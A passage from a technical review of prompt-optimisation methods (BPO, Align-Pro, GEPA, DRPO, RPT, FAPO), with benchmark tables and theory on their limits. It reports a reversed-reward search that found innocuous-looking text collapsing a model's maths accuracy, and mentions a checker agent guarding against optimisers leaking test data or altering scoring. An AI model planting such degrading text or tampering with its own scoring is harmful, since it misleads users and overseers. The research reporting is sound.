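| Qwen2-72B | −0.5 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | +5.7 | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| Average | +4.0 | +2.1 | −0.4 |

Controlling for response length roughly halves the average gain. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the two newest GPT-4 models, and GPT-4-turbo keeps almost no gain. Length control made little difference on the other four models, so length explains much of the gain for some models but not all. On Arena-hard, BPO helped Llama-3-70B but gave no gain on average.

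Zheng and colleagues were comparing BPO with their own prompter, PAS, so they had an incentive to find that BPO did badly. But the same length correction lowers PAS's win rate even more than BPO's, although PAS leaves the request unchanged and only adds a supplement of about 30 words at most. When both prompters started from Llama-2-7B, PAS led BPO by 8.3 points on the raw win rate and by only 0.9 points after length control.

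Human raters also gave the answers that PAS produced higher average scores than ordinary answers in all eight categories of question, by 0.19 to 0.47 points. These ratings weren't controlled for length either, but someone who asks a vague question may be glad of the extra detail in a longer answer.

A rewrite can also add requirements the user never had, which is a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues used the prompter five times in a row on a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. The second rewrite asked specifically about the length of the war and the Holocaust, and the third asked for a detailed analysis that included the possibility of more casualties. The fifth also asked about a scenario in which the code stayed unbroken "and the Holocaust could have been prevented", which is close to the opposite of the original worry. On a set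 of 80 questions, the gain from repeated rewriting rose up to the fourth round and fell slightly in the fifth.

Even a single rewrite can change what the user asked for. BPO turned a request to open a discussion "about a given topic" into one about the future of artificial intelligence. In requests to summarise a passage, it tends to change the passage as well as the instruction. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of long texts in the training data.

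### Does it make answers more accurate?

Tests with known correct answers avoid much of the trouble with judges, since extra detail alone doesn't raise the score. In *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran BPO's prompter on five benchmarks covering science questions, school mathematics, reasoning and common sense. They also had each target model rewrite the questions for itself, with no additional training.

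| Target model | Original questions | Target rewrites them itself | BPO rewrites them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 41.1% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.8% | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.7% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

BPO raised average accuracy for every model, so it does more than make answers longer. But on Qwen2-7B, the most accurate of the four, nearly all of the gain was possible without BPO's training. A prompter trained on preferences from 2023 may add little for a model that already rewrites prompts well.

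Zhu and colleagues trained a model, MePO, to rewrite requests clearly and precisely while preserving the original information. It did better than BPO on all four models. But with the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B, its average gain was only 0.2 points, and accuracy on the easier set of science questions fell from 95.0% to 92.3%. Llama-3.3-70B, the newest model targeted in these tests, dates from December 2024 and is now two years old.

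One of MePO's successes also shows how hard it is to preserve a request's meaning. A word problem described phones bought in instalments, with 2% interest on each, but didn't make clear whether the interest was monthly or for the whole period. MePO changed this to "2% total interest rate". Zhu and colleagues present this as removing an ambiguity, which it does, but the rewrite relies on a guess, and a user with a real loan might have meant monthly interest.

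### The best prompter in theory

BPO's only explicit objective is to copy ChatGPT's rewrites. *Align-Pro*, by Trivedi and colleagues, starts from an objective and derives the best prompter for it.

Let x be the user's request and x′ a rewrite of it. The prompter produces x′ with probability ρ(x′ | x). The target model answers the rewrite, and a preference model scores the answer as a reply to the *original* request. The reward R(x, x′) is the average score of the target's answers to x′. A rewrite that changes the subject should therefore get a low reward, provided that the preference model gives off-topic answers low scores.

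The prompter starts as an ordinary language model with probabilities ρ₀. Training maximises

average R(x, x′) − λ × KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀).

The KL divergence, KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀), measures how far the trained prompter has moved from the initial one. It is the average of log(ρ/ρ₀) over the rewrites the trained prompter produces, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty weight λ controls how strongly training discourages this movement. A very large λ keeps the prompter as it was, while a very small one lets training increase the reward almost regardless of how strange the rewrites become.

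This objective has an exact solution:

ρ*(x′ | x) = ρ₀(x′ | x) × exp(R(x, x′)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best prompter thus multiplies each rewrite's initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose there are three possible rewrites and λ is 0.2.

| Rewrite | Reward | Initial probability | exp(reward/0.2) | Initial probability × factor | New probability |
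|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 4.43 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20.1 | 6.03 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90.0 | 9.00 | 0.46 |

The products add up to 19.46, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. The expected reward rises from 0.51 to about 0.69. Rewrite C goes from the least likely to the most likely, but the prompter still chooses one of the others more than half the time because the penalty discourages it from dropping them.

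In practice nobody can add up the products for every possible rewrite. Trivedi and colleagues approximate the solution by training the prompter with PPO.

### Align-Pro's experiments

The experiments used two small prompters, Phi-3.5-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and two frozen target models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4 compared answers to the rewritten requests with answers to the originals on 100 samples from each of three datasets. The table gives wins and losses for the rewritten requests, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

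| Prompter and target | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi and Llama | 60–24 | 46–37 | 63–26 |
| Qwen 1.5B and Llama | 65–23 | 67–23 | 63–30 |
| Phi and Qwen 7B | 59–27 | 58–27 | 46–46 |
| Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 7B | 56–30 | 59–25 | 59–27 |

Trivedi and colleagues write that Align-Pro consistently outperforms the baseline, but one of the twelve comparisons was a 46–46 draw, and a 46–37 lead in another could be chance. The other ten leads are too large to be chance. Across all twelve, the rewritten requests won 701 times and lost 345.

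It is less clear what baseline the rewritten prompts beat. The prompter is told to rephrase a text in detail for another language model. In one published example, the user asks about the benefits and risks of minimally invasive heart surgery. The baseline answer should come from the plain question, but it opens by offering a refined version of the text for use by another language model. Apparently the target model had received the rephrasing instruction along with the question. If this happened throughout the experiment, the baseline was unfairly weak. A length limit also cut the same answer off before it reached the risks, and GPT-4 marked it down for being incomplete.

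The table also lacks a comparison with an untrained prompter, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of rephrasing. As with BPO, the rewrites add many requirements. A one-sentence question about misunderstandings of the 2008 financial crisis became a paragraph that required "meticulous terminology" and ended with a remark about training another language model. GPT-4 gave the resulting answer 8 out of 10 and the baseline 7.5, partly because the baseline had less detail.

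### Can the KL penalty buy a match with retraining?

Trivedi and colleagues also compare their ideal prompter with an ideal retrained model. They define the gap as the retrained model's expected reward minus that of the frozen model with the prompter. If the largest possible reward is 1, they prove that

gap ≤ D₁ + D₂ − λ × KL(ρ* ‖ ρ₀).

D₁ is the distance between the retrained model's answers and the frozen model's answers to the original request. D₂ is the average distance between the frozen model's answers to the original request and its answers to the initial prompter's rewrites. Both are total variation distances, which run from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no answers in common). Training the prompter doesn't change D₁ or D₂, so it can lower the bound only through the last term.

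From this, Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a KL divergence of (D₁ + D₂)/λ can be enough to perform about as well as retraining. The arithmetic is right, because that much divergence makes the right-hand side zero. But nobody can set the divergence directly, because once λ is fixed, the rewards and the initial prompter determine ρ*, which determines the divergence.

In the three-rewrite example, suppose that D₁ and D₂ add up to 0.3.

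| Penalty weight λ | Expected reward | KL divergence | KL divergence needed | λ × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.58 | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 6.0 | 0.11 |

Lowering λ lets the prompter move further from its starting point, but it also raises the divergence needed. The divergence cannot exceed 2.30, its value when the prompter always chooses rewrite C. The last column peaks at about 0.16, so the bound never reaches zero at any penalty weight.

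The same problem arises in general. The trained prompter does at least as well on the objective as the initial one, whose penalty is zero, so λ × KL can't exceed the improvement in expected reward. In the example with λ = 0.2, the improvement is 0.18 and λ × KL is 0.10. To meet the budget, the prompter would therefore have to raise the reward by at least D₁ + D₂, and whether a prompter can do that was the original question.

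None of this proves that prompting must fall short. The formula is an upper bound, and the true gap may be much smaller.

### What a prompter can't change

A prompter can only mix answers that the target model already gives to some prompt. If it uses one rewrite 70% of the time and another 30%, the user gets a 70–30 mixture of the target's answers to those rewrites. The mixture's expected reward can't be higher than that of the best single rewrite, which is 0.9 in the example above.

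Retraining can change the probability of each answer separately. Suppose a good answer has reward 1 and a bad one has reward 0. The frozen model gives the good answer 50% of the time on the original request and 60% of the time on the best rewrite, so no prompter can get above 60%. Trivedi and colleagues' ideal retrained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty weight for retraining, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.2, the good answer's probability rises from 50% to 99%.

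If some rewrite brought out the good answer every time, though, prompting would do better than retraining, because the penalty on retraining keeps the retrained model from giving that answer quite 100% of the time. The result therefore depends on whether the target model is already capable of the desired behaviour and whether a prompt can bring it out. This often seems true of the qualities that judges reward, such as detail and clear structure, which would help to explain why BPO tied with DPO. On some tasks, GEPA has even outscored reinforcement learning that updates the model's weights.

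A Google DeepMind experiment gives a clear example of a behaviour that a prompt can't bring out. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with a different bias, and every bias was equally likely. The networks then had to adapt to just two equally likely kinds of coin, one that came up heads 20% of the time and one that came up heads 80% of the time.

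After ten heads in a row, an ideal predictor for the new situation gives heads a probability of about 80%, because no coin there is more biased than that. An ideal predictor for the original training data gives 11/12, or 92%. A prompt made of invented flips can shift this second predictor's estimate of the bias, but can't restrict it to the only two biases possible in the new situation. A long prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would make it treat the coin as fair, which is certainly wrong.

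Genewein and colleagues tried every possible prompt of six coin flips, as well as soft prompts of up to 25 vectors. None reached the ideal, but training all of the weights did. A large language model might understand a sentence explaining that there are two coins, so the result matters mainly for behaviour that no wording can produce.

The amount of new information a prompt can supply is also limited. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves an upper bound on what a transformer, the usual design for language models, can learn from a prompt of any length.

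*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several further limits for prompts made of ordinary tokens. A prompt that is very short compared with the answer has little effect on the later parts of the answer. One far longer than the request and the answer can leave the request with so little influence that different questions get the same reply. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

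Part of their argument is counting. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰ ten-token prompts and 50,000²⁰ twenty-token answers. If the target always chooses its most probable token, each prompt leads to one answer, so for any given question, ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the twenty-token answers. However, nearly all twenty-token answers are gibberish, and the count doesn't measure how many of the useful ones a prompt can produce.

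## How do language models search for better instructions?

No known algorithm can reliably find the best prompt, so practical optimisers look for a better one. Many use a language model to propose candidates, and the main change since 2022 has been how much information they give that model to work from.

### Five early methods

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which shows a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks what instruction could have produced them. APE tests every guess on a small batch of examples, then runs further tests only on the guesses that do well. The selected instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks, with a typical score of 0.810 compared with 0.749. Zhou and colleagues also asked for variations on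 the best guesses, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so they left this step out by default.

OPRO, described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives a language model a list of its earlier prompts with their scores, worst first, along with a few sample problems, and asks for a prompt that would score higher. Each step adds at most eight new prompts to the list. In one such list, from *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), "The answer is" scores 51 and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. The difference might indicate to a model that it helps to start working before giving an answer.

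The best-known instruction found by OPRO is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction. The scores don't show why mentioning a deep breath should help. Learning from scores alone also gets harder as the number of possibilities grows. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 search this way for the shortest route through a set of cities, it found the best route in all five problems with 10 cities, two of five with 20, and none with 50.

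ProTeGi, from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), adds written criticism. A language model describes what is wrong with a prompt, based on examples where it failed, and then edits the prompt to fix it. The description is called a "textual gradient" because it gives a direction for the change, though it involves no calculus. In each round, beam search expands several good prompts into many new candidates and keeps the best few. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) gives the usual settings as four prompts, six rounds and batches of 64 examples. A survey, *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), reports gains of up to 31% over the initial prompts.

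EvoPrompt imitates biological evolution. It maintains a population of prompts and has a language model change them (mutation) and combine them (crossover) (Zhou and Cheng, *What Should the Reflector See?*, 2026). For the shop's emails, crossover might combine a prompt that defines "refund" well with one that defines "delivery" well.

MIPROv2 chooses worked examples as well as instructions. It runs the system on training inputs and saves successful runs as possible examples. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), MIPROv2 had 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples to choose from for each prompt, which makes 324 combinations for one prompt and over 100,000 for a system with two. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to estimate which choices tend to do well and tries more of those.

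### GEPA step by step

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) uses written criticism, like ProTeGi, and a pool of prompts, like EvoPrompt. It can also improve systems that contain several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. It starts by scoring the seed prompt on every validation example. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. If the system has several prompts, choose one to change, taking them in turn.
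3. Run the parent on a minibatch of three training examples and record the traces, meaning everything the models wrote, including their reasoning and any use of tools.
4. Score the outputs and collect written feedback on them.
5. Give a reflection model the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and ask it for a new prompt.
6. Run the new prompt on the same three examples. If it scores higher than the parent did, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set. Otherwise discard it.

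When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

GEPA gets its written feedback from the program that computes the score. A program that checks an answer against a list of constraints identifies which ones the answer broke. An ordinary reward reduces this to a number, but GEPA includes the details in its feedback. For computer code, the feedback can be the compiler's error messages, and for questions that require several documents, it lists the documents the system has not yet found.

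GEPA also has the reflection model record any specialised facts it finds in the feedback, since the target model may not have them later. The resulting prompts can be long. In one system, the seed prompt for a second round of searching was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimised version gives lengthy instructions to search for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document describes a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the query should be about the region.

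Three examples are a weak test for accepting a new prompt. If the old and new prompts each have an independent 50% chance of getting any example right, the new one will still score higher 34% of the time despite being no better. The validation set is meant to catch candidates that pass by luck. The test can also reject good edits, because a fix for a rare error won't raise the score unless that error appears among the three examples, and no edit can pass if the old prompt already gets all three right.

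### Choosing a parent

GEPA chooses the next prompt to edit from all those that have the best score on at least one validation example. If it always edited the prompt with the highest average score, it could use up its whole budget on that prompt without finding an edit that helps.

Suppose the pool for the shop's emails contains three candidates, and the validation set has four emails. A correct label scores 1.

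| Email | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel, customer wants money back | 1 | 0 | 1 | A, C |
| Question about opening hours | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Plain refund request | 1 | 1 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Late parcel, customer does not want money back | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

Each of the three candidates is best, or tied for best, on at least one email. GEPA then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C. It keeps B because only B gets the last email right.

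Of the remaining two, A is among the best on three emails and B on two. GEPA picks the parent at random in proportion to these counts, so it picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. B and C have the same average, but only B contains something that A lacks.

With finer-grained scores, this rule could keep the prompt with the highest average in the pool from ever becoming a parent, if that prompt came a close second on every example. GEPA could still return it at the end, because it makes the final choice by average score.

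A variant, GEPA+Merge, adds crossover for systems with several prompts. If one line of descent has an improved search prompt and another has an improved summary prompt, it combines both prompts in one system.

### How well does GEPA work?

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with two target models, the open Qwen3 8B and the closed GPT-4.1 Mini. For Qwen, they also compared GEPA with GRPO, which they used to train the model's weights.

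| Task | Qwen: seed | Qwen: GRPO | Qwen: MIPROv2 | Qwen: GEPA | GPT: seed | GPT: MIPROv2 | GPT: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 46.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| IFBench (precise constraints on answers) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
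| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 78.57 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 49.33 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 58.20 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 53.03 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

On Qwen, GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer rollouts. But over 90% of its lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer, and it was ahead by less than a point on average on the other four. Those are the two tasks in which GEPA's feedback listed the missing documents. GRPO received only a score, so the comparison partly measures the value of that extra information. GRPO also trained only a small set of added weights here, although training all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer gave a similar result.

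GEPA scored six points lower than GRPO on AIME. The test has only 30 problems, which each system attempted five times, so the gap is nine answers out of 150. With so few problems, both this gap and GEPA's ten-point gain on AIME with GPT-4.1 Mini are uncertain.

Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026), mostly at Cisco, point out in *FAPO* that these were single optimisation runs. They repeated the GPT-4.1 Mini experiments three times with a newer reflection model, Claude Opus 4.6. GEPA's prompts averaged 64.5 over the six tasks, close to the original 65.2, so the overall result holds up well. The AIME gain did not hold up, as the average rose only from 51.1 to 52.7.

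The largest gain was on HotpotQA, and much of it probably came from the format of the answers. HotpotQA counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected words. With an instruction from Kassianik and colleagues' own optimiser to keep answers brief, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on the validation set rose from 39.2% to 65.7%.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested different ways of choosing parents, keeping the rest of GEPA the same. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule improved the average by 12.44 points. With the simplest rule, always choosing the best prompt, reflection produced about half that gain (6.05 points). A beam of four prompts gave 5.11. GEPA's rule was best on all four tasks, which makes luck a less likely explanation, even with single runs. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's six-task average from 65.22 to 66.36 but lowered Qwen's from 54.85 to 52.40.

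The same search can also lower a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward and had GEPA look for harmless-seeming additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME. It found a prompt with remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the words "final answer", copied from the formatting instruction, instead of the number. Irrelevant text can therefore make a prompt fail even when it contains all the right instructions.

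### Searching for alignment instructions

GEPA's feedback came from tasks in which a program could check the output. A request for advice has no single correct answer, and what makes a good reply depends on the request. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (DRPO), Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-4 Turbo choose the scoring criteria for each query. It selects two to five from a list of 14, including helpfulness, factuality, safety, empathy and admitting limitations, or proposes new ones. It then scores the reply from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the reward is the average.

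Suppose a user asks who won yesterday's match, and a model without internet access invents a result. The reply might score 5 for clarity but 1 each for factuality and admitting limitations, an average of 2.3. The optimiser uses the written comments that come with the scores to decide what to add to the prompt.

DRPO searches in two stages. It first improves the answers in 16 worked examples, revising each one up to five times. These examples can be reused for any target model. It then writes a system prompt for a specific model, starting from a line such as "You are a helpful assistant." This stage uses beam search, keeping two prompts and trying three revisions of each over 20 rounds, for a total of about 120 candidates. Each round tests the prompts on a single query, so the scores are noisy. In use, the target model receives the system prompt and the two worked examples most similar to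 the user's query.

Singla and colleagues tested DRPO on 800 requests and compared it with URIAL, a hand-written prompt with three worked examples. GPT-4 Turbo scored the replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. "Base" models have not been trained to follow instructions.

| Target model | Plain prompt | URIAL | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
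| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.07 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (closed) | 4.14 | 4.21 | 4.55 |

Singla and colleagues write that DRPO lets base models outperform versions trained to follow instructions. When the trained versions are given a plain prompt, this is true for Mistral and Llama 2 but not for Llama 3, where the base model scored 3.88 and the trained one 4.07. The URIAL result for the Llama 3 base model may be a copying error, because its five component scores all match those for Mistral 7B Instruct.

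The only closed model they optimised was gpt-3.5-turbo, which then scored higher than GPT-4 did with a plain prompt (4.24). Nearly nine-tenths of its improvement was in depth (from 3.30 to 4.07) and engagement (from 3.55 to 4.58), while factuality rose only from 4.41 to 4.53. The optimised prompt includes instructions to tell stories, use analogies and ask the user questions, so the replies became closer to what the judge was instructed to reward. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo chose the criteria, rewrote the prompts and judged the final replies, and no human raters checked the scores.

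Singla and colleagues omit safety scores because every method scored near the maximum. The experiment therefore can't show whether DRPO makes a model safer.

The worked examples produced most of the improvement on open models. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 4.04 with the examples and a basic system prompt, almost the same as with both optimised parts. It scored 3.67 with only the optimised system prompt, almost the same as with no optimisation. The system prompt mattered more for gpt-3.5-turbo, which scored 4.34 with the prompt alone and 4.42 with the examples alone.

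Choosing criteria for each query also seems to matter mainly for the examples. When Singla and colleagues used a fixed list of criteria in the search for a system prompt, Mistral 7B Instruct's score fell only from 4.06 to 4.02, but it fell to 3.86 when they used the fixed list for the examples. The fixed list was a strong alternative because it consisted of the qualities that the benchmark measures. Greedy search and random sampling both scored 4.02, so the search method mattered much less here than it did for GEPA.

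### What should the reflection model see?

Zhou and Cheng compared nine ways of choosing which evidence to give the reflection model and which of the resulting candidate prompts to select, using a search similar to GEPA's. Qwen3.5-9B was both the target model and the reflection model. In each of 20 rounds, the target model answered 20 training examples using the parent prompt. The optimiser drew five groups of three from these examples, and the reflection model wrote one new prompt per group.

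The table shows how much six of the strategies improved test accuracy. The last column leaves out LiveBench-Math, where gains were much larger than elsewhere.

| What the reflection model sees | Average gain, five datasets | Average gain without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | +8.0 | +1.5 |
| A balance of failures and successes | +7.5 | +2.3 |
| Random examples in every second round, otherwise none | +5.2 | +3.3 |
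| No examples, but candidates must pass a test | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| Random examples | +3.6 | +1.2 |
| No examples, and no test | +1.4 | 0.0 |

Failures were the best evidence on average, mainly because of LiveBench-Math, where they helped raise accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, three other strategies in the table did better on average than failures did.

Showing the model only failures led to edits that broke more of what already worked on IFBench, but not on LiveBench-Math. On IFBench, the final prompt spoiled 19.2% of the answers that had been fully correct, compared with 11.5% for balanced evidence. On LiveBench-Math, failures-only evidence spoiled 7.5% and balanced evidence 25.0%.

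Testing the candidates also helped. When the model was given only the task description and the current prompt, with no examples, the score rose by 1.4 points if its first candidate went straight to the validation set. The score rose by 4.5 points if five candidates first had to beat the current prompt on three examples. That is slightly more than the gain from showing the model random examples and using the same kind of test. For this small model at least, some of the improvement credited to reflection may come from writing several candidates and testing them.

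Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once, so gaps of a few points between strategies may be due to chance. They also found that a better validation score does not guarantee a better prompt. On graduate-level science questions, the nine strategies raised validation scores by 4.9 points on average but lowered test scores by 1.7.

*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflective Prompt Tuning (RPT), which runs the current prompt on the entire training set instead of a small group of examples. One model writes up to three criticisms of each wrong answer, and a clustering program groups similar criticisms into recurring problems. The optimiser then revises the prompt using a report on those problems and the reports from all earlier rounds. These reports can show that a problem has persisted after two attempted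 fixes, which the three examples in a GEPA minibatch would not reveal.

With GPT-5 as the optimiser and GPT-4.1 as the target, RPT's final prompts averaged 74.3 on three reasoning tasks, compared with 61.5 for GEPA and 63.6 for an earlier version of MIPROv2. About two-thirds of RPT's 12.8-point lead over GEPA existed before the search began, because its seed prompts averaged 62.0 and GEPA's 53.2. RPT gained 12.3 points from its seeds and GEPA 8.3, though GEPA gained more on HotpotQA, where it started much lower. RPT also depends on a strong optimiser. With GPT-5 mini as the optimiser, it averaged 68.5, behind the 71.6 of ACE, which builds up a list of useful strategies and inserts it into a fixed prompt.

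RPT can also improve how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its error rate. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 was initially wrong 44.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.438, so its confidence carried almost no information. After optimisation, it was wrong 31.6% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.241. The Brier score fell by more than the error rate, so the model became better at signalling doubt as well as more accurate.

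### Changing the system as well as the prompt

Some failures aren't caused by a prompt's wording. For example, a better prompt may not help if a system searches only three times and the evidence is in a fourth document. FAPO (Fully Automated Prompt Optimization), which Kassianik and colleagues released in June 2026, gives the whole optimisation to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent runs the system, examines the output of every step, and separates failures that a prompt might fix from those that need a structural change. It tries prompts first and changes the system's settings or code only if prompts seem insufficient. A second agent checks that each proposal doesn't leak test data or alter the scoring.

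Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six tasks and three target models, averaging three runs of each. FAPO scored higher in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. The table shows scores averaged across the three target models.

| Task | GEPA | FAPO | Difference | What FAPO changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 48.5 | 83.8 | +35.3 | Prompts and structure |
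| IFBench | 48.5 | 80.7 | +32.2 | Prompts and structure |
| LiveBench-Math | 52.6 | 62.0 | +9.4 | Prompts |
| HotpotQA | 61.8 | 68.3 | +6.5 | Prompts |
| PUPA | 90.7 | 94.9 | +4.2 | Prompts |
| AIME | 36.6 | 33.6 | −3.0 | Prompts |

The two largest differences come from changes that GEPA was not allowed to make. On HoVer, FAPO added one or two more rounds of searching. On IFBench, it added ordinary code that edits the model's answer to satisfy the constraints, which is sensible in a product but doesn't make the model better at following instructions. These results also varied a lot between runs, depending on whether the agent found a structural change.

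On the other four tasks, FAPO won nine of twelve comparisons, with an average lead of 4.3 points. All three losses were on AIME. Even these results may reflect more than differences in the prompts. Kassianik and colleagues mention that GPT-5.4 mini became competitive only with a higher token limit and more reasoning effort, but don't say which tasks this affected. FAPO also had a full programming agent to analyse failures, while GEPA used a single reflection model.

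In a separate test that allowed only changes to the prompt, GPT-5 matched descriptions of software flaws to the standard categories of the US National Vulnerability Database. FAPO raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 76.1%, or about 33 more correct answers out of 827, by adding the database's own conventions for easily confused categories. Without these conventions, GPT-5 may have interpreted the flaws well enough but lacked the information to choose between two plausible labels.

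## Does prompt optimisation still help strong models, and on which tasks?

Prompt optimisation still helps some strong models a good deal, but others gain nothing. The type of task predicts the gain better than the model's strength does. The evidence only partly supports the idea that prompt optimisation matters less as models improve, although stronger models need less explanation and many of the largest gains so far came from small models, old models or poor seed prompts.

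### Smaller gains for larger models

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for shrinking gains in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*. They ran EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and BPO on two large models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the average change over the three methods. The first two tasks are scored by the number of correct answers, and the other two by comparing the output with human-written texts. All four scores run from 0 to 100.

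| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews on a five-point scale | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sorting news into four topics | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Summarising chats | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Simplifying sentences | +0.5 | +1.3 |

EvoPrompt had the largest average gain, 1.3 points, and BPO had none. The review and news tests had 500 examples each, so half a point is two or three answers. Gemini's starting score on film reviews ranged from 55.6% to 57.6% across the three methods, which is more than any of the methods changed it.

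To see whether size was the reason, Zhou, Wu and colleagues ran EvoPrompt on Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, accuracy rose by a relative 12% for the smallest model and 5.9% for the largest, compared with 1.1% for DeepSeek V3 (from 56.0% to 56.6%).

The optimised prompts suggest why the large models gained so little. The seed prompt for news was "Identify the category of the text", followed by the four topics. EvoPrompt's final version for DeepSeek V3 asks for the "main topic of the content" and lists the same topics. The new wording adds no information for a model that could already follow the seed prompt. The experiment therefore shows that swapping synonyms has little effect on large models. It is weaker evidence about edits that add information, such as the database conventions that FAPO gave GPT-5, and it included no reasoning models.

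### Rules that help one model and hinder the next

Extra instructions can also reduce accuracy. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three hand-written prompts on school mathematics. One was the problem alone, and another added a request to think step by step. The third set strict rules that the model use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and no outside common sense.

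| Target model | Problems | Bare problem | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-4o, thinking step by step, adjusted for the missing guests twice. The strict rules prevented this error, but they also led GPT-5 to read "two times older" as three times as old, because understanding the phrase's usual meaning takes common sense.

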